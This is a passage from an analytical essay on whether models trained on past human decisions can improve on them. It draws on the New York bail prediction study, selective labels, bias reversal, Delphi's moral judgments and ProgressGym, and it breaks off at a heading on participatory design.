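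Generalisation partly answers the claim about missing insight, because the model produced conclusions that no expert already held. But it did so by combining sentences full of facts, and a file that records only "interviewed" or "rejected" contains much less information to combine. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

Selection may not apply to many institutional records either. A hospital that sends difficult cases to specialists creates the right sort of data, but a college whose assessors all read similar forms does not. Computer scientists have therefore tried to estimate who the better judges are. Guan and colleagues modelled 31 eye doctors separately and learned how much weight to give each one. This produced better diagnoses than training on the doctors' average opinion, when checked against the verdicts of three retinal specialists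 who discussed each disagreement. However, the weights depended on how well each doctor's model helped to predict other doctors' grades, so a mistake that all the doctors made would not lower any doctor's weight.

A newer method, in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), estimates the skill of each person who demonstrates a task. It outperformed competing methods even when only about 10% of the examples were good. But the researchers had set one part of the method to match the true share of good examples, and nobody knows that share for a real archive.

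### Errors and aims that the judges share

The claim about repetition is too broad, since a model need not repeat mistakes that differ from judge to judge. It will repeat mistakes that most judges make, and it may make them more often than the judges do. If the 60% of chess players who missed the good move had all made the same blunder, that blunder would have won the vote every time.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine chess models, each trained on players at a particular level. Each model plays better than the players it was trained on, and they compare playing against it to facing a committee instead of one person. The models still make many human blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. In one position, the models predict that players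 will keep choosing a tempting but wrong move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a vote among players below that level would not correct the mistake.

The cut-off in the invented college reduces randomness as a low temperature does, so the model that used grades and group interviewed nobody from group B. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (2025) points out that noise is not always undesirable. The panel's inconsistency had given the applicants from group B their only chance of an interview.

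Other methods can do much better than the people in the record, but they need a separate measure of success. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that much work on imitation assumes the expert already performs as well as possible. It combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. The chess program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, with the rules of chess determining who won each game.

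Chess players agree that the aim is to win, and Goldberg's psychologists agreed that they were trying to match a diagnosis. Removing noise helped in both cases because the aim was already settled. A model of a college's admissions panel could likewise be more reliable than the panel at finding the applicants the panel wants. But if the college should want different applicants, a vote among the panel's members will not show that, because they were all judging by the old standard.

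## Does it help to train on outcomes instead of decisions?

A college that no longer trusts its panel's standard could train a model on what later happened to the students instead of on the panel's decisions. Several economists recommend this wherever a decision depends on a prediction. A bail judge, for example, has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court. A model can learn to predict that from records of who came back, without learning how judges decide. Training on outcomes can remove the noise in judges' decisions and also reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

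### Bail in New York

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied these decisions in New York City, where state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants from November 2008 to November 2013, and set aside just over a quarter for a final check. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

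The model learned to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. In 110,938 cases held out from training, its predictions conflicted most with the judges' decisions about the riskiest defendants. Among the 1% of defendants the model rated most likely to miss court, the judges had released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

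Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. If the city released as many people as the judges had, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If it accepted as many missed court dates as before, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%. The paper calls missed court dates in New York "crime", so its headline claim about cutting crime is easy to misread. In a second dataset, of 151,461 people facing serious charges in 40 large urban counties, "crime" also included new arrests. The gains there were smaller, with 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

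### The outcomes nobody saw

The records used in these simulations have a gap. If a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determined which cases have a label. Colleges have the same problem with applicants they rejected, and banks with people they refused a loan.

The simplest fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this could go wrong with an example in which judges see gang tattoos, which the data leave out, and never release a young defendant who has one. The young defendants they release all lack tattoos, so the assumption makes the jailed ones look safer than they are.

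However, this problem arises only when the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, because we then have to guess whether that person would have skipped court. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the result is certain, since a person in jail cannot skip court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked for a test in which the model only jailed additional people.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their model using differences in how strict judges are. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those the model rated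 riskiest, until the share jailed had also risen by 6.6 points. This would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%, about twice the stricter judges' reduction. Jailing only 2.8 points more would have been enough to match the stricter judges' 9.9%.

In the same test, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions. Jailing people in the order it ranked them cut missed court dates by 13.4%. The model did better than the judges it imitated, as in Goldberg's study of psychologists, but training on outcomes brought a much larger improvement.

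The full simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so it has to guess whether they would have missed court. As a worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The estimated reduction in missed court dates then shrank to 58.3% of its original size, and the estimated reduction in jailing to 44.2%. Real judges are unlikely to be that perceptive, so selective labels probably do not account for all of the estimated gains.

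### What else the judges may want

A model can predict missed court dates better than judges do and still make worse decisions, if the judges were also pursuing other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias and take it seriously in their bail study. It resembles Zhu and colleagues' objection that a single prediction target is too narrow.

Judges might care about violence, for instance, even though New York's law did not require them to consider it. The model trained on missed court dates would also have reduced new arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3% without jailing more people. A model trained to predict those arrests would have reduced them by 57.3%. Both models used the same defendants and features, so the difference comes from the label.

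Judges might also care about racial equality. Black or Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges' decisions and would have made up 90.1% under the model's. When Kleinberg and colleagues prevented the model from recommending jail for more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had jailed, it kept almost all of its advantage.

The study had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may also consider. It cites indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines, which suggests that they had been predicting badly rather than pursuing some other aim. This evidence is fairly weak, since judges may follow official guidelines for many reasons.

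Bail in New York is an unusually favourable case for training on outcomes because a law had already settled the aim. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude that predicting reoffending is enough to improve sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Hiring and college admissions look more like sentencing in this respect.

Results in courts have also fallen short of the simulations. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), written by two members of the bail team, reports that many tools in American criminal justice either predict no better than people do or have no effect on what happens. It attributes these failures to careless construction, including neglect of selective labels and omitted payoffs. Ludwig and Mullainathan also helped build a new tool for New York, which the city introduced in November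 2019. The old tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Judges still had the final say, and their decisions produced a three-point gap in favour of white defendants.

### How prejudice can reverse itself

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced past decision-makers were against a group, the more a model trained on outcomes will favour that group. They call this bias reversal.

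Their main example is a police officer who decides whether to search people for drugs or weapons. The records list facts such as age, place and time, but leave out how the person was behaving. The officer uses both, and searches someone when

Pr[carrying something illegal | records, behaviour] ≥ c − τ

Here c is the normal threshold for a search, and τ measures prejudice. It is zero for white pedestrians, but it lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians, so the officer searches them on weaker suspicion.

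Suppose there are 300 white and 300 Black pedestrians whose recorded facts are identical. In each group, 100 people look relaxed, 100 look nervous and 100 seem to be hiding something. Their chances of carrying something illegal are 5%, 20% and 50% respectively, so the true average in each group is 25%. With a normal threshold of 40%, officers search only the 100 white pedestrians who seem to be hiding something, and find something illegal on 50 of them. The records don't include behaviour, so a model trained on these searches estimates a 50% chance for every white pedestrian with the same recorded facts.

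The table shows what three models would predict for Black pedestrians as the officers become more prejudiced. The predictions for white pedestrians stay the same as in the first row.

| Threshold for Black pedestrians | Searches | Finds | Model 1: chance of a find, learned from searches only | Model 2: chance that officers search | Model 3: chance of a find, counting everyone unsearched as innocent |
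|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no prejudice) | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 15% | 200 | 70 | 35% | 67% | 23% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 300 | 75 | 25% | 100% | 25% |

With a threshold of 15%, officers also search the nervous Black pedestrians, most of whom are carrying nothing. These fruitless searches lower Model 1's prediction for Black pedestrians to 35%. If the police now use Model 1 to decide whom to search, with a threshold of 40%, they will search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

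Models 2 and 3 do show the familiar pattern of "bias in, bias out". Model 2 predicts the human decision, so more searches of Black pedestrians mean higher scores for them. Model 3 predicts finds, but counts everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing. Prejudiced officers find more on Black pedestrians simply because they search more of them, so Model 3 scores them as higher risk. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical applications also fill in missing outcomes by assuming that nothing would have been found.

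The result also holds when prejudice leads to fewer labels. If a manager demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the few Black people who get jobs will tend to be exceptional. A model trained on employees' performance will then overrate other Black applicants with similar résumés. By the same logic, if a manager applies a lower standard to help a group, the model will underrate other applicants from that group.

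Bias reversal depends on several conditions:

- Outcomes are known only for the people whom the decision-maker selected.
- The decision-maker knows something useful that the records leave out.
- The prejudice takes the form of a different threshold. A stereotype that leads officers to misjudge one group's risk could have other effects.
- The outcomes themselves are accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones, a model will learn from false labels.
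- The model can tell the groups apart, either because it uses race or because other features reveal it.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice, and the three kinds of model behaved as the theory predicts. But because they simulated the prejudice, the test does not show how often real records meet these conditions.

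*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a later study of bail in New York, suggests that reversal often won't be enough to protect a group. In the study, a conventional model trained on the outcomes of released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than those of white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or commit a new offence. Training on outcomes didn't remove the effects of earlier decisions from the model's features. If police and prosecutors have treated Black people more harshly, a Black defendant will have more past convictions than an equally risky white one, and the model will give him a higher risk score because of them.

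Arnold and colleagues corrected each feature by estimating how much it differed between Black and white defendants of equal risk, then subtracting the difference. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how all defendants would have behaved. The correction removed the racial gap in scores. Together with the better estimates for jailed defendants, it also reduced the model's average squared error by 12.1%. But their measure of misconduct includes new arrests, so the corrected model could still reflect prejudice in policing.

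### Choosing what to predict

Outcomes can correct some mistakes in a record of decisions, but somebody has to choose which outcome to use. Research on knee pain shows that this choice can matter a lot. Black Americans with arthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, in stress for example, or the grading system, which is decades old and comes from studies of white British patients, might be missing something.

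Researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the pain that patients reported as labels instead of radiologists' grades. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. The average gap in pain between Black patients and the rest was 10.6 points on the study's scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for 43%.

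Some of the unexplained pain therefore had a cause that was visible in the X-rays, and a network trained to copy the grades would probably have missed it too. This supports Zhu and colleagues' claim about missing insight, because the patients knew something that the experts' judgments left out. It also shows that a model can use such knowledge if somebody collects it and makes it the label. The choice of patients also mattered. Networks trained on a mixed group of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, but one trained on the same number of X-rays, with none from Black patients, accounted for only 2.3 times as much.

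If doctors used the network's scores to judge severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. But nobody has shown that these extra patients would benefit. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using.

An outcome label can also understate need. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work by Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Suppose two people have equally bad diabetes, but one sees specialists and costs $8,000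 a year, while the other cannot easily get to a clinic and costs $5,000. Even a perfect prediction of cost would rank the first ahead of the second for extra help, although they are equally ill.

Cost and pain are both outcomes that a hospital can define without using doctors' past decisions. Its choice between them determines whether a model is trained to identify patients who will be expensive or patients who are suffering. The records can show how well a model predicts each outcome, but the hospital has to decide which one matters.

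### Facts and rules

A model that predicts only facts, with a written rule then applied to them, may not avoid the need for human judgment. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap between people's factual answers and their judgments about rules. They wrote four simple rules, covering office or school clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each rule they collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each version of the task.

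In the factual version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation if a person had ticked any of them. In the other version, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should give the same answers, but they differed by a statistically significant amount for 37.8% of the meals and only 3.5% of the comments. Telling people in the factual version about the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, did not eliminate the difference.

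Models trained on the factual answers found violations too often. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would have if the researchers had discarded 50% to 95% of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are accusing someone of breaking a rule, because a mistake could hurt that person, but they did not test this directly.

If this is right, a system that combines factual predictions with a rule will be harsher than the people who would otherwise apply it. Some institutions may want that, but others may see people's leniency as part of how the rule is meant to work. Asking people to judge violations directly preserves the leniency, but the result then depends on whom the developers ask. All the labellers in this study came from one online platform, and Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgments to vary between groups, cultures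 and periods.

### Goals a computer can check

AI has gone far beyond the human record in some fields where a computer can check whether an answer is right, most clearly in mathematics. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, including proofs no mathematician has ever thought of. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. A few months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each (Willison, 2026). Kakaes, in *Transformation*, describes how 10,000 of the company's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

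These results are strong evidence against any general claim that AI cannot improve on what people have done. A record of old proofs does not limit a program that can try new arguments and check whether they work.

People still have to write down what the computer should check. The Xena blog gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this in a two-line statement. But AI has also proved a theorem in Lean whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. *How to Formalize All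 of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warns that translating mathematics into code carelessly could do lasting damage.

Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's theorem is supposed to say, so they can recognise a bad translation of it. People don't agree in the same way on what makes someone a good employee or a defendant safe enough to release, and the data can't settle the question. For bail, New York's legislature chose the risk of missed court dates as the criterion, while most other places also ask judges to consider public safety. A defendant who reliably comes to court but is likely to commit a burglary would therefore be a good candidate for release in New York and a poor one in most other places.

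Someone also has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that sometimes a tool's builders set this threshold alone, sometimes government agencies set it, and sometimes the two work together. They do not mention defendants or victims of crime having a say.

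## What can a record of past judgments not tell us about improvement?

A court or a college that has to choose a goal might hope to find one in its own files. Zhu and colleagues think the files leave out something important. They give their reasoning in only a sentence or two, but it seems to run like this:

1. A model trained only on past judgments can learn only what the records contain or imply.
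2. The records contain what people decided, in the situations they faced, with the options they had.
3. To know how things could be better, someone has to know more than this: what untried options would do, why people decided as they did, what the decisions are for, and what people value now.
4. So a model trained only on past judgments does not know how things could be better.

A further step leads to participation. Stakeholders know some of what is missing, so designers should ask them.

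The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to question. The first would be false without the words "or imply", because a model can combine facts that no single person knew. The second fits a spreadsheet of interviews and rejections, but a court's files also include written opinions, appeals and dissents. The third lists four gaps, and some are much easier to fill than others.

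### Options nobody tried

Some American courts send defendants text messages to remind them of their court dates. Green (2018), in *"Fair" Risk Assessments*, explains that a model trained on records from before the reminders keeps predicting as if nobody got one, so it overestimates how many people will miss court. Following Koepke and Robinson, Green calls these errors "zombie predictions".

Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of defendant used to miss court, and reminders cut this to 12%. A court that predicts risk from the old records and jails everyone above 15% would keep jailing all of these people. Because of the selective labels problem, the court could never discover the mistake from its new records.

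No defendant in the old records got a reminder, so more of those records would not show whether reminders work. The court could find out with an experiment, by texting reminders to a random half of the people it releases and comparing the two halves. Past differences in practice can sometimes take the place of an experiment, as the differences between strict and lenient judges did in the New York bail study. A general-purpose model might also help if it was trained on text about reminders in another city, because it could suggest them to the court. Untried options are therefore a serious gap in one institution's records, but not a limit on machine learning in general.

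A risk score only ranks defendants and does not produce new options. Green worries that reformers who concentrate on fairer scores will lose interest in other ways of reducing crime, such as food stamps and education in prison. Somebody has to think of an option before anyone can test it, and a defendant who missed court because she had nobody to look after her children may be well placed to suggest one.

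### Reasons and tacit knowledge

Suppose a recruiter rejects two applicants with identical features. She thinks one would hate the travel and the other was rude on the phone. Both get the label "rejected". If the firm later removes the travel from the job, it should reconsider the first applicant, but it cannot tell from the labels which applicant that is.

To address this, the firm could ask recruiters to write down their reasons. These notes would be useful, but they would not always be honest or complete. The assessors at St George's, for example, would probably not have written "foreign name" as a reason.

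Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. Zhu and colleagues want designers to draw on it, though they don't define the term. The term usually means knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, as when a nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before she can explain how she knows.

Training a model is in one way a good method for capturing this, because nobody has to explain anything. The chess models learned to play from lists of moves, without any player describing how to choose one. But the features have to include the clues the expert uses. If the nurse goes by the colour of a patient's skin and the hospital records only temperature and pulse, a model cannot learn to judge as she does, though adding a camera might solve that problem.

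The psychologists in Goldberg's study worked only from test scores, and whatever they noticed beyond a weighted sum of those scores added little accuracy. Because they saw only scores, the study is a poor guide to how much a nurse notices at the bedside. People can also judge a written case differently from a situation they are in. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently on paper than when they had to act in virtual reality.

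Even with better features, a record of past judgments would miss what people know about how the decision process itself should change. A recruiter may have learned over the years that the interview favors confident talkers who turn out to be bad at the job. But she records only a yes or a no on each applicant, so somebody would have to ask her to find out that she thinks the firm should scrap the interview. Her answer may then be difficult to use, since Zhu and colleagues admit that designers lack a good understanding of how people's suggestions translate into changes to an algorithm.

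### Two goals that fit the same record

A record may also not show what the decisions were for. Suppose a college has one place each year and two applicants for it. A panel estimates how each applicant would score on the same exam at the start and end of the course.

| Year | First applicant | Second applicant | Panel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: 50 to 80, gain of 30 | Ben: 50 to 65, gain of 15 | Ana |
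| 2 | Carla: 60 to 85, gain of 25 | Dev: 55 to 70, gain of 15 | Carla |
| 3 | Emma: 40 to 70, gain of 30 | Finn: 45 to 60, gain of 15 | Emma |
| 4 | Grace: 75 to 90, gain of 15 | Hugo: 35 to 75, gain of 40 | Not yet decided |

The panel may want the student who will finish with the highest mark, or the one who will learn the most. Both goals fit all three past choices, but the first now favours Grace and the second favours Hugo. Any mixture of the two goals fits as well. Suppose the panel gives each applicant a score of

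w × (final mark) + (1 − w) × (gain)

Every value of w from 0 to 1 gives the right answer in the first three years. In year 4, Grace's score minus Hugo's is 15w − 25(1 − w), or 40w − 25, so Grace wins if w is above 0.625 and Hugo wins if it is below. The record also fits stranger goals, such as always choosing the woman or whoever comes first in the alphabet.

This is a simple case of a well-known result in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the observed behaviour earns the highest possible reward. More than one function always fits. If a reward function fits, so does the same function with every number doubled. A function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all choices equally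 good.

Doubling the numbers is harmless because it never changes which choice is best. Problems arise when different goals lead to the same choice in every old case but different choices in a new one, as the college's do. Allowing for human error makes the goal even harder to identify, since a choice that doesn't fit could be either evidence about the goal or a mistake. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming, for example, that simple goals are more likely, but that assumption comes from them, not from the behaviour.

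Ten thousand more choices like the first three would leave w just as uncertain. A better model might infer from other colleges' prospectuses which goals are common, but that would not help much. The college needs a case where the two goals conflict. It could ask the panel to choose between Grace and Hugo, and if the panel picked Hugo, w would have to be 0.625 or lower. A series of such questions could identify the panel's goal fairly precisely. But the panel may never have thought about the difference. Its answer would then be a new decision rather than evidence of a goal it already had, and it is fair to ask why the panel alone should make that decision.

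Criminal sentences raise the same problem. Green lists four purposes of a sentence: preventing the offender from committing more crimes, deterring other people, rehabilitating the offender, and giving just punishment. A five-year sentence might serve all four, so it does not show how much weight the judge gave each one. Reoffending is the only outcome that researchers have measured rigorously enough to train models on. A judge who sees the resulting risk score may therefore give more weight to keeping people locked up, which would change sentencing policy without public debate. Green describes this as a danger but does not measure whether it happens.

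### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the college knew exactly what its panel had been aiming for, it could still ask whether that was a good aim. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this difficulty in a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740. He complained that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thought it was extremely important. He argued that an "ought" expresses something new, so the writer has to explain how it can follow from entirely different statements.

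"The panel has always aimed for high final marks" describes the panel's past aims. It doesn't imply that the college ought to aim for high final marks without another premise, such as "the college ought to keep the aims it has always had". That premise might be true, but admissions data cannot establish it.

Records are still useful despite this gap. Once the college accepts that it ought to admit the students who will learn the most, data on who learns the most becomes very valuable. Hume's point is also about what follows logically, so past judgments could still be evidence of what is right, just as a good doctor's diagnoses are evidence of who is ill. But we can check the doctor against later tests, whereas to treat the panel's choices as evidence of what a college should aim for, we have to assume that the panel is good at judging aims. A person who reads the same files faces the same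 gap as a machine does.

It applies equally to stakeholders, whose wishes do not by themselves show what a college should do. The missing premise could be that people should have some say in decisions that affect them. This is more plausible than "colleges should do what applicants want", which few people would accept. The proposal by Zhu and colleagues seems to depend on something like the weaker premise, which is a moral claim that they would have to defend as one. Stakeholders do have one practical advantage over an archive, because a designer can ask them why they hold a view, put objections to them and see whether they change their minds.

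### Delphi, a model of moral judgments

Hume's gap looks like less of a problem if the record itself consists of statements about right and wrong. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on such a record, made up of 1.7 million examples of moral judgments about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from an advice column and from internet forums where people confess things or ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on an online platform supplied most of the judgments. Delphi labels "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

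On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, matched them 60.2% of the time without any examples and 82.8% with 30 examples. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. The comparison favours Delphi because it was the only one of these models trained on the collection. Like the test at St George's, it measures only agreement with the judges and can't show whether they were right.

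Talat and colleagues argue that averaging opinions is the wrong way to answer a moral question. They cite a contest, described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. The errors cancelled out because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no answer of that kind, so an average only identifies the prevailing view, even where most people are prejudiced, as they are against the Roma in parts of Europe. They also point out that attitudes to slavery and to gay people changed because some people disagreed with the majority, and that a model that simply issues moral verdicts gives dissenters nobody to argue with.

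Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that such a model can at best mimic the people it learned from, at the time they were asked. This is close to the first premise of the forward-looking argument.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi's answers looked like survey results, such as "seven out of ten people thought this was wrong." An answer like "it's wrong" expresses a moral opinion instead of reporting that people hold it.

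For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 anecdotes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, together with 626,714 verdicts from other users. They trained models to predict how the verdicts would be divided. One version can also distinguish confidence that people are evenly split from uncertainty about which way they all lean, which a bare prediction of 50% would confuse. This keeps disagreement visible but doesn't establish which side is right. Lourie and colleagues say that people must still decide which norms to build into a system, and they leave that task aside.

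In another test, Jiang and colleagues checked Delphi against statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, applied to many groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements that described the world as it is, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by social and economic status. It disagreed with only 0.2% of the statements that described how the world should be, such as "poor people should have the right to own property". So Delphi had picked up some of the difference between "is" and "ought", although it still denied certain rights to homeless people.

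The researchers then paid workers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public, many of them about race or gender. Retraining on the corrections reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. More data helped here, but the researchers first had to decide which parts of the original record were likely to be wrong.

The choice of people matters as well. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 language models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from one of Delphi's sources, and compared the answers with those of 100 American workers. All 11 models' answers were closest to those of workers under 40. Eight models' answers were closest to those of people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and the other three to those of the lowest earners. These patterns may not be very reliable, because the sample was small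 and the workers agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. The workers had also answered in 2019 and 2020, at least four years before the models did, and some norms may have changed in between.

### Reflective equilibrium

Delphi's approach comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed collecting people's judgments about particular cases and looking for the principles behind them. Twenty years later, he argued that moral thinking has to work in both directions. Sometimes we change a principle because it conflicts with a judgment we are sure of, and sometimes we give up a common judgment because it conflicts with a principle we are sure of. He called this process reflective equilibrium.

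Suppose the members of an admissions panel believe they should favour the children of former students, but also believe nobody should get a place through family connections. Once they notice the conflict, they may decide to stop favouring those children, even though they all thought it was fine the day before. They would then have improved their policy using only beliefs they already held.

In cases like this, reflective equilibrium is a serious objection to the forward-looking argument, because a record that included both beliefs would imply a criticism of the panel's own practice. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't block this inference, since both beliefs are already about what ought to happen.

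Talat and colleagues also object that conflicting moral judgments cannot add up to a consistent set of prescriptions. Jiang and colleagues reply, citing reflective equilibrium, that philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That is true of philosophers, but Delphi's training pulls its answers towards the workers' labels, with no step that looks for conflicts or settles which belief should give way. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30, and genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only one of the two directions of reflective equilibrium, and they recommend combining learned judgments with explicit principles.

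A more capable model could do much more of this work by reading a college's policies, listing the conflicts and setting out ways to resolve them. But the panel could also make its beliefs consistent by keeping the preference for former students' children and weakening its principle about family connections. Both solutions are consistent, so somebody has to judge which belief is worth keeping.

### Learning from moral change

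The last of the four gaps concerns values that have changed since people made the judgments. A college, for example, can keep a model up to date by asking people again every year. Experiments can show what follows from acting on a value, but not whether the value is a good one. A more ambitious idea is to learn from the changes themselves. Old books, newspapers and court papers contain dissent, proposals for reform and moral arguments, and over several centuries they also show which of these succeeded.

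Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this idea. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English, and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. They then measured each model's values with a long questionnaire about moral dilemmas, loyalty, religion and similar subjects.

A second model, the one being tested, goes through history a century at a time and learns from the answers of each century's stand-in. One test measures how well the model keeps up with the values of the century it has reached, and another measures how close it comes to the values of later centuries. In a third, the model and the simulated population influence each other, and the score depends on where the population's values end up.

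The simplest forecasting method extends a straight line. If p₁ and p₂ are the preferences of two successive centuries between two answers to a question, coded as 1 or −1, the forecast for the next century is

p₃ = 2p₂ − p₁

When an answer changes from −1 to 1 between the two centuries, the method extends the change and forecasts 3, which means a strong preference for the new answer. If both centuries gave the same answer, the method forecasts that answer again, so it cannot predict the first change on any question.

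Forecasting did not clearly help. In the test of predicting later values, a method that matched each century in turn, without forecasting, scored highest at 31.7, while the best forecasting method scored 31.3. In the test with mutual influence, a more complicated forecasting method scored slightly higher, at 39.0 against 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

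The stand-ins are a weak point because all of them began as Llama 3, a modern model, before being trained on the historical texts. Their answers about the foundations of morality were similar in every century. Some basic moral beliefs may have stayed the same, or the answers may still have reflected Llama 3's modern training. Qiu and colleagues admit that the stand-ins can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They also doubt that extending trends can produce new moral concepts, which they think drove much of the progress in the past. They suggest that AI could help with moral philosophy instead.

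The prediction test rewards a model for coming close to the values of later centuries, so in effect it treats whatever came later as better, even though Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. This gives the right result for the abolition of slavery. But in the early twentieth century, many reformers campaigned for the forced sterilisation of disabled people, and a number of American states made it law. A model in 1900 that was rewarded for predicting the values of 1930 would have scored well by endorsing forced sterilisation.

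Better forecasting would not solve this. The abolitionists of 1800 and the eugenicists of 1900 both wanted to change the accepted view, and both left plenty of writing for a model to learn from. We need a reason to say the model should follow the abolitionists and not the eugenicists, such as the principle that enslaved people and disabled people deserve the same respect as everyone else. The archives contain that principle, but they also contain arguments against it.

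## How do participatory and value-sensitive design find out what should change?

If a college can't learn from its files what it should aim for or what it has failed to try, it can ask people. But people often don't know what they want from a system that doesn't exist yet, and they know things about their work that they can't put into words. Participatory design and value-sensitive design offer methods for dealing with these problems.

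### Unions and their computers

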